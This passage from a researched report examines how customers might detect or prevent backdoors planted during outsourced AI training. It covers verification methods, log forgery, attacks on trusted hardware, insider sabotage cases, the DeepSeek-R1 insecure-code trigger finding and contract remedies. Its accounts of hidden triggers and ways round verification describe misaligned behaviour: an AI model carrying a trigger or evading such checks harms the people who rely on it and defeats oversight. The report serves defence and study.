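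Smoothing also can't correct a model that gives the same wrong answer for every input close to a given one, because averaging over those inputs gives that answer too. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, give the example of a tax authority that buys a fraud detector. The seller has given the detector a secret list of favoured people whose returns it always passes. The detector can give the wrong answer for every input close to one of those returns, and the list is too short to affect overall accuracy noticeably.

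The 2024 paper proposes asking the model about random inputs instead of nearby ones. It compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program $P$ adds and subtracts numbers on a clock face with $N$ hours, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To find $x+y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and computes

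$$P\big(P(x,+,u),\,+,\,P(y,-,u)\big)$$

If all three steps are right, which happens about $0.85^3\approx61\%$ of the time, the result is $(x+u)+(y-u)=x+y$. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. After 301 attempts, that answer is wrong less than once in 10,000 times. An attacker who sabotaged the program's answer to one particular sum would gain nothing, because the user almost never asks for that sum directly.

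The same trick can work on a model if the true answers follow a simple rule. Suppose a borrower's real risk is a weighted sum of the numbers in the application. The bank can then work out one applicant's risk from the model's answers about several random, ordinary-looking applications, because Snoogle can't corrupt many of those answers without failing the accuracy test. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved versions of this for rules that are close to weighted sums, polynomials and some shallow decision trees. The bank can do this without reading the model's weights or trusting the model, as long as it is right about the kind of rule.

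In a different analysis from 2024, by Paul Christiano and others, the attacker chooses the rule and the input to be classified is random. Defence is again possible for some kinds of rule and impossible for others.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models. The bank might reasonably guess that risk is close to a weighted sum of income, debt and a few other numbers, but then it could fit a simple model itself and might not need Snoogle. Nobody has a comparably simple rule for deciding whether a photograph shows a stop sign.

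## Can a trainer prove that the training was honest?

If a backdoor can escape every test of the finished model, the customer can try to check the training instead. The driver-assistance company in the first example chose the architecture and supplied the photographs. If it also fixed the settings, the trainer would have a definite procedure to follow. Several methods can produce evidence that the trainer followed it. They vary widely in cost, and most require the company to trust somebody else, such as a second trainer or a chip maker.

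### Repeating part of the run elsewhere

The simplest check is to have another provider do the same work. Jia and colleagues designed a version of this for customers with no training machines of their own. The customer splits the training into short stretches, gives all of them to one provider, and downloads the weights after each stretch. It also has other providers repeat a few randomly chosen stretches with the same starting weights, data and settings. Because the first provider does every stretch, it has no obvious way to tell which ones the customer is checking.

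Honest providers should return similar models. A dishonest provider has to teach the network a backdoor as well as the ordinary task, which makes its model different. The customer measures the difference between every pair of returned models and looks for the tightest cluster of measurements, which should come from pairs of honest providers. If the first provider's measurements don't fit that cluster, the customer treats it as malicious.

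Jia and colleagues found that comparing weights directly is unsafe because an attacker can train a backdoored model whose weights stay close to a clean model's. They instead compared behaviour by covering parts of reference images and recording how each model's labels changed. Simulated attackers failed to evade this check even when they knew which images the customer would use.

In the main experiment, eight of the 16 providers were malicious, and each planted a different backdoor. The method identified 99.6% of the malicious providers, and it still worked with only three providers. Most of the tests used small image classifiers, including one for German traffic signs. The method assumes that malicious providers don't cooperate or plant the same backdoor. If half of them did, their models would resemble one another, and the customer might mistake them for the honest group.

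Checking only part of the run saves money but leaves gaps. Suppose the customer repeats a randomly chosen share $q$ of the training steps and catches every bad step that it repeats. A trainer who tampers with $b$ steps gets caught with probability

$$1-(1-q)^b$$

If the customer repeats a tenth of the steps, it catches a trainer with 20 bad steps about 88% of the time ($1-0.9^{20}\approx0.88$), but a trainer with one bad step only 10% of the time.

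The 88% figure also holds only if the bad steps are scattered. Jia and colleagues repeat whole stretches of training, so a trainer who puts all 20 bad steps in one stretch is back to a 10% chance of getting caught. They argue that this would rarely plant a lasting backdoor, because later honest training tends to erase one that the trainer doesn't keep reinforcing. The trainer also can't plan to save the bad steps for the last stretch, because they don't know which one it will be. This argument is weaker for language models, since Zhan and colleagues planted a hardened backdoor that mostly survived an honest developer's further training.

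Repeating a tenth of the run at each of two extra providers adds 20% to the computing cost. That would be $550,000 for a run like Olmo 3's, but about $10 for the $48 fine-tuning job described earlier. The customer also has to show its data to three companies instead of one, which a bank might refuse to do.

### Making honest runs match exactly

Jia and colleagues have to look for a cluster because honest runs don't match exactly. The customer can fix the random choices in advance, but rounding is harder to control because it depends on the order in which numbers are added. In a common number format that keeps about seven significant digits, $(100{,}000{,}000+1)-100{,}000{,}000$ comes out as 0 because the 1 is rounded away, while $(100{,}000{,}000-100{,}000{,}000)+1$ comes out as 1. Different GPUs divide long sums among their many small processors in different ways, so they add the same numbers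 in different orders.

If honest runs matched to the last digit, any mismatch would prove that somebody hadn't followed the procedure. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) makes honest runs match with software that has every GPU add numbers in the same order. The customer gives the whole job to at least two trainers and accepts the result if their final weights match. If they don't, a referee works out who is wrong. The customer can be the referee, even with a modest computer.

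Suppose two trainers disagree after a million steps. Each sends the referee hashes, which are short fingerprints, of its weights at 100 points in the run. The referee finds the first stretch of 10,000 steps where the hashes diverge, and the trainers redo only that stretch, sending a hash every 100 steps. One more round narrows the dispute to a single step. The trainers then compare hashes of the individual calculations inside that step until the referee finds the first one they disagree about. If they agree on its inputs but not its result, the referee does that calculation to see who was right. Each trainer redoes only about 1% of the run during the search.

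As long as one trainer is honest, the customer gets the correct model, even without knowing which trainer that is. This is a much weaker requirement than an honest majority. But if all the trainers collude and return the same weights, there is no dispute to settle. Arun and colleagues warn against choosing trainers that use the same outside data centre, since one fault or intruder there could affect them all.

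Fixing the order of addition slows training. On one type of GPU, training a Llama model with about a billion weights took 67% longer, and fine-tuning one with 8 billion took 126% longer. With two trainers, the customer would pay for about 3.3 times the original computing in the first case and 4.5 times in the second. The software also worked on only one GPU at a time, whereas training Olmo 3 needed 1,024.

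Exact repeatability adds less overhead if everyone uses the same hardware. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) puts the overhead at 1.6–8.2% for a 7-billion-weight Llama model on eight H100 chips. However, making one common way of dividing large layers among chips repeatable with existing software cuts the speed of communication between the chips by 64–89%.

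### Logs of the training

A customer with only one trainer could ask it to keep a log. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced a scheme in which the trainer saves the weights at intervals and records which data it used in between. A verifier reruns the training for some of these intervals and checks that each run reaches the next saved weights, allowing for rounding. To save effort, the verifier concentrates on the intervals where the weights changed most.

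Researchers soon found ways to forge these logs. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes an attacker who invents the intermediate weights, then slightly alters training examples until each set of weights appears to lead to the next. The forged log passes the check and takes less computation to make than an honest one. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) also describes logs that pass even though they include an update no honest training could produce.

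Forgeries of that last kind matter most to a customer worried about backdoors. The 2021 scheme was designed to prove that a trainer had done the work, so a forgery counted as a success only if it took less computation than training. But a trainer planting a backdoor can do all of that computation and still hide a few bad updates, particularly if they are too small to attract the verifier's attention.

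Liu and Sharma log every update instead of saving weights occasionally. A program running alongside the training records fingerprints of the weights before and after each update and of the data used. It links each record to the previous one and signs it. It also immediately replays a random 1% of the updates. A verifier can use the log to check whether the trainer used a particular document.

By the formula above, replaying 1% of the updates has about an 18% chance of catching a trainer who made 20 scattered bad updates, and about a 92% chance of catching one who made 250. Replay would therefore probably expose a trainer who secretly added 250 poisoned documents, each in a different update. If it were the only check, it would almost certainly miss a single bad update.

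For a language model with 2 billion weights, the log added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory used. The log is vulnerable because the logging program runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code to make tampering difficult, but they assume without proof that the trainer can't alter or imitate it. A trainer that did either could sign a false log.

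### Trusted hardware

Chip makers offer a stronger place to run such a program. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor, with memory encrypted under keys that the machine's owner doesn't have. The processor can also issue a signed report on the software it has loaded, which engineers call attestation. A customer could use it to oversee training in five steps:

1. The customer and the trainer agree on a training program, and the customer computes its fingerprint.
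2. The trainer loads the program into the protected area. The processor takes its own fingerprint of what it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
3. The customer checks the signature and compares the fingerprints. If the machine has GPUs, it also checks a report from each of them.
4. The customer sends the key that unlocks its encrypted training data.
5. The program trains the model and signs the final weights.

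The customer learns that the approved program produced the weights, without hiring a second trainer or revealing its data to the first. But *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one chip maker's version, cautions that attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that it is correct. If the approved program plants a backdoor, the attestation report will still be valid.

In 2020, this protection existed in ordinary processors but not in GPUs, and training entirely on ordinary processors was far too slow. *GOAT* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2020) combined the two. An unprotected GPU did most of the calculation, while the protected processor picked the examples and random numbers for each step, applied the updates, and rechecked a random sample of them. The protected processor also capped the size of every update so that no single bad step could change the model much. An attacker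 therefore needed many bad steps, and random checks were likely to catch at least one. The system ran 2 to 20 times faster than training in the protected processor alone, with a target of at least a 99.9% chance of catching the backdoor attacks tested.

GOAT's rechecking used a neat shortcut. Most of the work in training is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. If the GPU reports that $A$ times $B$ equals $C$, the processor can choose a random list of numbers $r$ and test whether

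$$A(Br)=Cr$$

For tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, this takes about 3 million multiplications instead of a billion, and a wrong $C$ is very unlikely to pass.

GPUs now have their own protection. Nvidia's H100 was the first to offer it on a large scale, although *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) points out that the H100 left its memory and the direct links between GPUs unencrypted. The next generation encrypts both. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, trained models with about 41 and 43 billion weights on eight of the newer chips and found that the protection reduced speed by 10–13%. If that figure held for 1,024 chips spread over many machines, the protection would add roughly $275,000 to $360,000 to the cost of a run like Olmo 3's, but Asad and Grunseid tested only one machine. They also work for Confidential.ai, a vendor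 in this field, and did not test security.

Security is the harder question. In 2025, researchers published two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets from protected areas. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both require physical access to the machine, because the attacker must fit a device between the processor and its memory. Both work because the encryption always turns the same data at the same memory address into the same scrambled text. Fixing this would require changing the processors.

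*TEE Anchor* notes that machines in well-guarded data centres are harder to attack this way. That helps against intruders, but not against a dishonest trainer who owns the data centre. *AMD SEV-SNP* also explicitly assumes that the cloud company won't tamper with the machine itself, though it doesn't assume that the company's software for managing the machine is trustworthy. A trainer who extracted a key that signs attestation reports could forge them.

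Trusted hardware is therefore most useful when the trainer doesn't own the machines. A contractor that rents GPUs from a large cloud company can't open up the servers. The customer then has to trust the chip maker, trust the cloud company not to help the contractor cheat, and hope that the design has no serious flaws. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, finds that extending the protection from the processor to the GPU gives attackers more targets, including the connection between the two.

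### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the statement is that certain weights came from running a known program on certain data. The trainer publishes commitments, which are short fingerprints that fix the data and weights without revealing them. The trainer then expresses the entire training calculation as equations between whole numbers and proves that the equations hold.

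The customer can check an enormous calculation without redoing it. Many proofs use a method called sumcheck. Suppose the trainer claims that four numbers $f(0,0)$, $f(0,1)$, $f(1,0)$ and $f(1,1)$ add up to $S$, where $f$ is a formula that gives a straight line when only one of its inputs varies. The trainer sends the customer the line

$$g(x)=f(x,0)+f(x,1)$$

The customer checks that $g(0)+g(1)=S$, picks a random number $r$, and asks the trainer to prove that $g(r)=f(r,0)+f(r,1)$. This new claim is about a sum of two numbers instead of four. If $S$ was wrong, the trainer must have sent a false line to pass the check. A false line agrees with the true one for at most one value of $r$, and the customer can choose from about $2^{254}$ values, so the trainer would almost certainly have to defend another false claim in the next round. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion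 terms takes 30 rounds. At the end, the customer needs a single value of $f$, which the trainer proves using its commitment.

With a zero-knowledge proof of training, the customer has to trust only that the proof software is correct and that certain mathematical problems are hard, and doesn't have to trust any trainer or chip maker. The trainer does almost all of the computation. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called Kaizen that produces these proofs. Proving one training step of an image network with 10 million weights took about 15 minutes and checking the proof took 0.13 seconds, according to a comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

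VeriLoRA, earlier called *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), reached much larger models by proving only fine-tuning. It trains just a small set of added weights. Each proof covers running the model on an example, working out the corrections and applying them. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, proving one update based on a single example took 122–249 seconds on one GPU, plus 156–554 seconds for the commitments. Checking took less than four seconds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) estimates that the proof takes about a thousand times as long as the update itself.

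Fine-tuning is so cheap that some customers could afford even this. Suppose a bank fine-tunes the slowest of these models for 1,000 updates, each based on 32 examples. If the proving time grows in proportion, the proofs would take about 92 days on one GPU, or $4,400 at $2 an hour, not counting the commitments. The bank could presumably finish sooner by dividing the updates among many GPUs. The same thousandfold increase would raise the cost of Olmo 3's main run from $2.75 million to $2.75 billion.

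The bank would also want proof that the trainer didn't leave out an update or slip in an extra example. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties the proof to the declared data, the settings and the rule for picking examples, so the proof fails if the trainer does either. Xia and colleagues report that this method takes 17–31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs, but they don't give a model size. The separate proofs can be combined into one certificate for the whole run.

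*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to prove that the final weights are close to the best possible ones, instead of proving every training step. This suits simple models better than deep networks, where trainers usually can't tell how close they are to the best weights.

These proofs have two other drawbacks. They cover calculations with whole numbers, but GPUs normally train with rounded decimals. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this mismatch unacceptable for training, because the proof describes a different calculation from the one the chips performed. A customer could ask for the weights that the whole-number calculation produces, provided those weights work well enough. The proofs also don't hide the training procedure. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025)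 observes that the procedure is often a trade secret, so the sellers with the most to keep secret would be reluctant to offer such a proof.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a system for the largest training runs that would avoid both problems. The trainer would publish fingerprints of its calculations during training, and an auditor would demand proofs for a few randomly chosen steps. The auditor would also install a device to record the traffic between the trainer's machines, so that the trainer couldn't invent a run. The team estimates that this would make training about 2–10% more expensive, not counting the proofs, and that a working prototype would take about 36 months. Nobody has built it yet, and the team lists 13 unsolved research problems. The system also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily after the first stage of training.

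### Proving a score instead of a training run

zkLLMPoT, published by Liang and colleagues in October 2026, proves how well a finished model does on a test. It doesn't prove how the trainer produced the weights, even though the paper's title includes "Proof of Training". The auditor first chooses what to measure, then the trainer commits to its weights, and only after that the auditor chooses the test texts. So the trainer can't adapt the model to the test or substitute a better model for the one it committed to.

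| | VeriLoRA | zkLLMPoT |
|---|---|---|
| What the proof shows | A fine-tuning update followed the declared procedure | A committed model gets a certain score on texts chosen by the auditor |
| Largest model | 13 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
| Time to prove | 122–249 seconds per update with one example | 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, 131 seconds for 13 billion |
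| Does a longer training run cost more to prove? | Yes | No |
| Can it reveal an undeclared training update? | Yes, if the proofs cover the whole run | No |

Liang and colleagues calculated the zkLLMPoT times for a 512-token test by adding up measurements of the main parts of the proof, using made-up numbers in place of a real model's weights. A complete proof would probably take longer. The system is faster than earlier proofs of training largely because it proves much less, though they describe it as more efficient.

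For a customer worried about backdoors, zkLLMPoT is an acceptance test that the trainer can't rig, but a backdoored model would still pass it, as it would any other. zkLLMPoT's certificate could help people who buy access to a closed model and want to know that its advertised scores are real. A customer who has the weights and its own private test data can run the test without it. Liang and colleagues warn against treating the certificate as a guarantee of a model's safety or origin.

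### Who picks the random numbers?

For some simple networks, a trainer can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training, so a proof of training has to cover them too. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested three solutions in 2022. The customer can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them properly, or a group of servers can generate them together.

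Joint generation works even if only one server is honest. Each server picks a random string of 0s and 1s and publishes a commitment to it. Once all the commitments are published, the servers reveal their strings and combine them position by position, writing 1 where an odd number of servers picked 1 and 0 elsewhere. The honest server's string makes each position equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the others picked. The commitments prevent a dishonest server from changing its string after seeing the honest server's.

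The easiest solution is usually for the customer to supply the random numbers. It can send a single random seed, from which the agreed program generates all the others. Jia et al. and Arun et al. already let the customer set the starting weights. In GOAT, the protected processor draws the random numbers. VeriLoRA takes the random starting values of the added weights as an input to the proof, so a customer who uses it would still need to supply or check them.

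### Buying computation and buying expertise

According to Goldwasser and colleagues, a more serious limit is that proofs of training help only a customer who outsources only the computation. The driver-assistance company can use a proof because it decided how the trainer should train the classifier. A travel company that asks a contractor for "an assistant that sounds like us" is also buying expertise. The contractor picks the starting model, the data and the program, so a proof would show only that the contractor followed its own plan.

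The training plan can contain the backdoor. If a contractor declared ProjectDiscovery's partly poisoned examples as its training data, it could truthfully prove that it carried out every update as declared and still deliver the same backdoor. The travel company could hire another expert to review the data and code before training, but the reviewer would have to recognise the poisoned examples. The contractor might also refuse to show its methods to a potential competitor. Goldwasser and colleagues left this problem for future research.

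Even a customer with its own experts usually starts from somebody else's model. If the customer downloads Qwen and pays a cloud service to fine-tune it, a proof of the fine-tuning starts from the weights that Alibaba published. The proof covers a job that may cost $48, but not the much larger training run that produced those weights.

Customers can also supply poisoned data without knowing it. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues assume that the data contains nothing malicious. If it does, a proof will correctly confirm that the trainer followed instructions, even though the resulting model has a backdoor. The proof may still help after someone discovers the backdoor. Because the trainer committed to the data before training, investigators can check that they are searching the same photographs the trainer used.

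## Has anyone sabotaged training outside the laboratory?

People have sabotaged AI training at companies, but in the best-documented cases they were insiders damaging their own employer's work, not trainers deceiving a customer. The other incidents cited in discussions of this threat are weaker evidence, and none is a confirmed backdoor in a model's weights.

| Case | What happened | What is missing for a confirmed backdoor |
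|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2024 | An intern interfered with a colleague's training runs | Any sign that he wanted a working model with hidden behaviour |
| Beijing technology company, 2024 | An engineer deleted models and training material | Any altered model |
| SAP and Hugging Face, by 2024 | Researchers gained access that would have let them tamper | Any tampering with customers' models |
| Caffe Model Zoo, 2017 | A model file didn't match its published fingerprint | Any sign of malice |
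| Malicious model files | The files run harmful code when somebody loads them | Hidden behaviour in the weights |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | A security company measured less secure code after politically sensitive prompts | Evidence of intent, and a successful replication |

### The intern at ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for what it called malicious interference with model training. It made its public statement in October, after a report had spread on WeChat. According to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024), the company said the intern hadn't affected any commercial project and that rumours of 8,000 affected GPUs and millions of dollars in losses were exaggerated.

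ByteDance then sued the intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. The company said the tampering took place in June and July and that he was dissatisfied with how the team shared its resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). The court found that Tian had breached his contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan (about $75,000), but rejected the larger claim and the demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026, according to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

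In a podcast released in October 2026, Tian admitted that he had used a chatbot to write a program that stalled or stopped another intern's jobs about five times over ten days. He said he did it because that intern was taking computing power from quieter colleagues, and he denied touching anyone else's experiments.

Former colleagues responded the same day, under their own names, with a much more serious account. They say the sabotage lasted from March to the end of July and affected two projects. According to Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), they accuse Tian of adding noise to the weights of a text-reading model that one project relied on, and of making another model's training increase its errors instead of reducing them. They also say he made the logs show normal values, and changed how the program shuffled its data so that nobody could repeat a failed run to find the cause. *Ethical Challenges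 Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, a report from December 2024, had already alleged five months of attacks that included altered checkpoints.

These allegations are not court findings, and Tian had not answered the new ones by mid-October. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) argues that they contradict his stated motive, because code that keeps machines busy with useless training doesn't free them for anybody else. This argument holds only if the colleagues are right about what the code did.

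If they are right, Tian had most of the powers of a training-level attacker, since he could change the order of the data, the training code and some of the weights. He apparently used them to make training fail, so his colleagues knew something was wrong and spent May to July looking for the cause. By their account, they still found the altered code only by chance, on 30 July, and traced it to Tian through the machine's login records. Someone planting a backdoor would want the training to go well, so the team would have had much less reason to search.

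Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes a second insider case, at a Beijing technology company. An engineer's department had moved to new servers and lost its right to use the old ones, but his password still worked. In September 2024 he logged in and started deleting another department's files. The command ran for 17 hours before anyone stopped it, and the company lost 89 terabytes of training material and models. Prosecutors concluded that he wanted space to run an outside acquaintance's model on the company's machines. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal. He destroyed models instead of secretly changing them, but the same access would presumably have let him overwrite a file.

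### Access that nobody abused

Researchers at the security firm Wiz got into private AI files at SAP and Hugging Face, but these break-ins were research, not attacks. Wiz's published accounts of them describe what an intruder could have done to a customer's training.

An AI training service has to run its customers' programs, because a training job is a program. In *SAPwned*, Wiz reports that its researchers signed up to SAP's service as an ordinary customer, ran a job, got around the limits on what it could reach, and became administrators of the system that ran everyone's jobs. They could view or edit training data and code that SAP had sorted into folders by customer. They could also have replaced the software that SAP's service ran, or interfered with other customers' models. A customer would have had little chance of noticing, because the model would still have come from SAP.

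Wiz reported the problems to SAP on 25 January 2024. SAP made a first fix in February, but the researchers bypassed it within two weeks. SAP finished the fixes on 15 May, 111 days after the first report. Wiz says no customer data was compromised, but it doesn't explain how anyone ruled out an earlier intruder.

Wiz's researchers uploaded an altered copy of GPT-2, an old language model, to Hugging Face. When the site ran it, they could issue commands on its machines and collect passwords and keys that might have given them access to other customers' private models. They also found they could overwrite other customers' AI applications, which are hosted in a separate part of the site. Wiz worked with Hugging Face on repairs, and Hugging Face has since adopted Wiz's security products. Because Wiz gained a customer from its findings, its warnings about the rest of the industry should be read with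 some care, although Hugging Face's announcement confirms that the two companies worked together on the platform's security.

### A fingerprint that didn't match

An attacker who can't get into the trainer's machines might swap the model on its way to the customer. In 2017, Gu and colleagues looked at how well the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of trained image models, would have prevented this. Each of the 39 models it listed had a web page that linked to the weights, usually on a third party's server, and was supposed to give a hash, or fingerprint, of the file.

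Twenty-two pages had no hash. The page for Network in Network, a well-known model, had a hash that didn't match the downloadable file. That page had 49 stars and 24 comments, but no comment mentioned the mismatch. The page's history contained one older hash, which didn't match either.

Most likely, as Gu and colleagues suspect, the model's author updated the file and forgot to update the hash. Still, the episode shows that a changed file could sit in a popular repository without anyone complaining. The Zoo's download program checked the hash correctly, but people who clicked on the link themselves could skip that step. Conversion tools also let people use the Zoo's models in other software, including Google's TensorFlow, so a bad file could have spread well beyond the site.

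A matching hash would have shown only that the file was unchanged since the hash was computed, not that the model was free of backdoors. Anyone could edit the Zoo's list, so an attacker could have added a backdoored model with a valid hash.

Repositories now scan the contents of files as well. By the time of Wiz's research, Hugging Face was scanning uploads for malware and for dangerous instructions in pickle files, and it put a warning on files that failed. It still ran such models on its own machines because many users depended on the pickle format. These scans check for harmful code but don't examine how the weights will make a model behave.

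### Malicious files are a different problem

Most of the malicious models found in public repositories run harmful code when somebody loads the file. The code may steal passwords or give an attacker control of the computer before the model has answered any questions.

Malicious code in a model file is easy to confuse with a backdoor in the weights. Researchers at Wiz altered GPT-2 so that it answered ordinary questions normally but carried out a command whenever the prompt contained a secret keyword. They did this by putting code in the file that changed the surrounding software. The network had learned nothing new, although to a user the keyword would look just like a backdoor trigger.

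Harmful code in a model file and a backdoor in the model's weights require different remedies. A customer can avoid the code by insisting on Safetensors, a format that stores the weights without any program to run, and a file scanner may also catch it. Neither helps with a backdoor like the one in ProjectDiscovery's version of Qwen, which consists only of ordinary weight values. For the same reason, a count of malicious files on a repository doesn't indicate how many models have backdoored weights.

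### DeepSeek and the politically sensitive prompts

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, has come closer than any other commercial model to looking backdoored. The American security company CrowdStrike gave it 50 programming tasks and varied whom the code was for, a detail irrelevant to the tasks. The researchers tried 121 variations and repeated every prompt five times. They ran the weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app couldn't affect the answers.

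*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (CrowdStrike, 2025) reports that 27.2% of the programs DeepSeek's model wrote had severe security flaws when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Without such details, 19% had security flaws. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, also made the code significantly worse.

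The Tibet figure is weak evidence on its own. Each variation produced 250 programs, so 27.2% is 68 of them. If the baseline also rests on 250 programs, the equivalent number is about 48. A gap that large would appear by chance about 3% of the time in a single comparison, and CrowdStrike had 120 variations to compare with the baseline. The better evidence is that several of the significant results involved subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. Another language model graded the programs and was right about 91% of the time on a sample that a person had also graded.

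At least one attempt to reproduce the result has failed. LessWrong user gersonkroiz reported in *gersonkroiz's Shortform* that the trigger words did not produce worse code, but warned that the method might be to blame. A reader who went through the data told gersonkroiz that the model seemed to write insecure code about 85% of the time even without them. If so, the trigger words had little room to make the code worse. That rate would also suggest that the two groups defined insecure code very differently.

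If the effect is real, one explanation is deliberate sabotage. *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, from Tom's Hardware, relays this possibility from the Washington Post, which got no reply from DeepSeek. Flawed code would be a less obvious way to harm a disfavoured group than a refusal. The weights certainly reflect some political training, since the model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after working out a detailed plan. But training a model to refuse openly is very different from training it to plant security flaws.

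CrowdStrike thinks deliberate training for insecure code is unlikely. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values", and training a model to do so may have taught it negative associations with certain names, which could then have made its code worse when those names appeared. Tom's Hardware reported that code for the Islamic State was worse than code for Tibet or Taiwan, which fits this explanation well. A general link between disreputable names and bad work would produce that ranking more naturally than a campaign against Beijing's political opponents, though Beijing also opposes the Islamic State.

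An experiment on a later DeepSeek model makes the accidental explanation more plausible. For *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code, which made it misbehave more generally, and then on up to about 43,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers. The misbehaviour faded in standard tests but persisted when the instructions mentioned coding. So two ordinary rounds of training can produce something very like a trigger as a side effect. But the experiment started with deliberately bad data, and nobody has shown that DeepSeek-R1 was trained in a similar way.

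The size of the effect also suggests an accident. ProjectDiscovery's backdoor worked in all 50 trials, whereas mentioning Tibet added about eight flawed programs per hundred. A saboteur who controlled the training could have caused a much larger effect, but one who wanted deniability might choose a small one. CrowdStrike had all of the model's weights and still said that it lacked the information to identify the cause.

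### What the lack of a confirmed case can show

Reese and colleagues call the threat real, though they reported no coordinated backdoor attack on a widely deployed system. The example in their summary, an intrusion detector that an attacker might poison, is hypothetical.

How reassuring the lack of a confirmed case is depends on how likely a real backdoor would have been to come to light. Let $B$ be the possibility that some commercial trainer has planted one in a widely used model, and let $d$ be the chance that the public would know about it by now. After hearing of no such case, the probability of $B$ is

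$$P(B\mid\text{no case})=\frac{P(B)\,(1-d)}{P(B)\,(1-d)+1-P(B)}$$

Someone who starts out thinking $B$ is 10% likely should lower that to about 1% because of the silence if $d$ is 90%, but only to about 8% if $d$ is 20%.

For some attacks $d$ is probably high. If a backdoor stole passwords from thousands of programmers, investigators would eventually connect the thefts. $d$ is much lower for a trigger meant for one target and used once. The scanners are weakest on large language models, and a victim may see only what looks like an ordinary mistake. Companies that do find something may also prefer not to disclose it.

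Finding a trigger in a model might not confirm sabotage, because models also pick up natural Trojans by accident. An investigator still has to show that somebody put the trigger there on purpose. In the ByteDance case, the evidence against Tian came from login records, files in his directory and eventually his own admission. An outside customer who buys or downloads a model has no such evidence.

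Cases may be rare because criminals have easier options. A malicious file can take over a computer as soon as somebody opens it, while a backdoor in a model's weights does nothing until the victim uses the model and the trigger appears. That makes a backdoor a poor choice for an ordinary thief. It would suit a patient attacker with a particular target, but such attackers are also the least likely to appear in any public record.

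## What protection do contracts, signatures and laws give the customer?

A customer that can't check a model thoroughly can at least get the trainer's promises in writing. How much those promises protect the customer depends on what they cover and whether anyone could prove that the trainer broke them.

### Why an accuracy clause doesn't cover a backdoor

The driver-assistance company would probably write its acceptance test into the contract as a service level, a measurable standard such as 98% accuracy on its private photographs. A backdoored classifier that scores 99% meets that standard. If the contract contains no promise about how the trainer builds the classifier, the company may have to sue for fraud, which is much harder to prove than a missed target.

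The company could also ask for a warranty, which is a promise that a stated fact is true. A warranty of training integrity would be the most useful here. A trainer who plants a backdoor breaks that promise on the day of delivery, even if nobody ever uses the trigger.

| Clause | Example | Effect if the model has a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Service level | 98% accuracy on private photographs | The trainer has met it |
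| Warranty of training integrity | The weights came only from the agreed data, code and settings | The trainer has breached it, but the customer has to prove that |
| Audit right | The customer's expert may examine the data, code and logs | The expert may find evidence, if the trainer kept any |
| Liability cap | The trainer pays at most the last 12 months' fees | The customer may recover only a small part of its loss |

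An audit right works best if the contract also lists the records the trainer must keep, such as checkpoints and fingerprints of the training data. The company can then easily prove that the trainer failed to produce a required record, even if it can never prove that a backdoor exists.

A backdoor could easily stay hidden until after the customer's deadline to sue. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every US state applies to sales of goods, a buyer normally has four years from delivery to sue, even if it didn't know about the defect, and a contract can shorten that to as little as one year. Courts don't always treat software as goods, but other kinds of claim have deadlines too.

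The sums involved may also be too small to deter anyone. Let $p$ be the chance that the customer discovers the backdoor and proves its case, $L$ the payout, and $G$ the trainer's gain from cheating. Damages alone deter the trainer only if

$$p\,L>G$$

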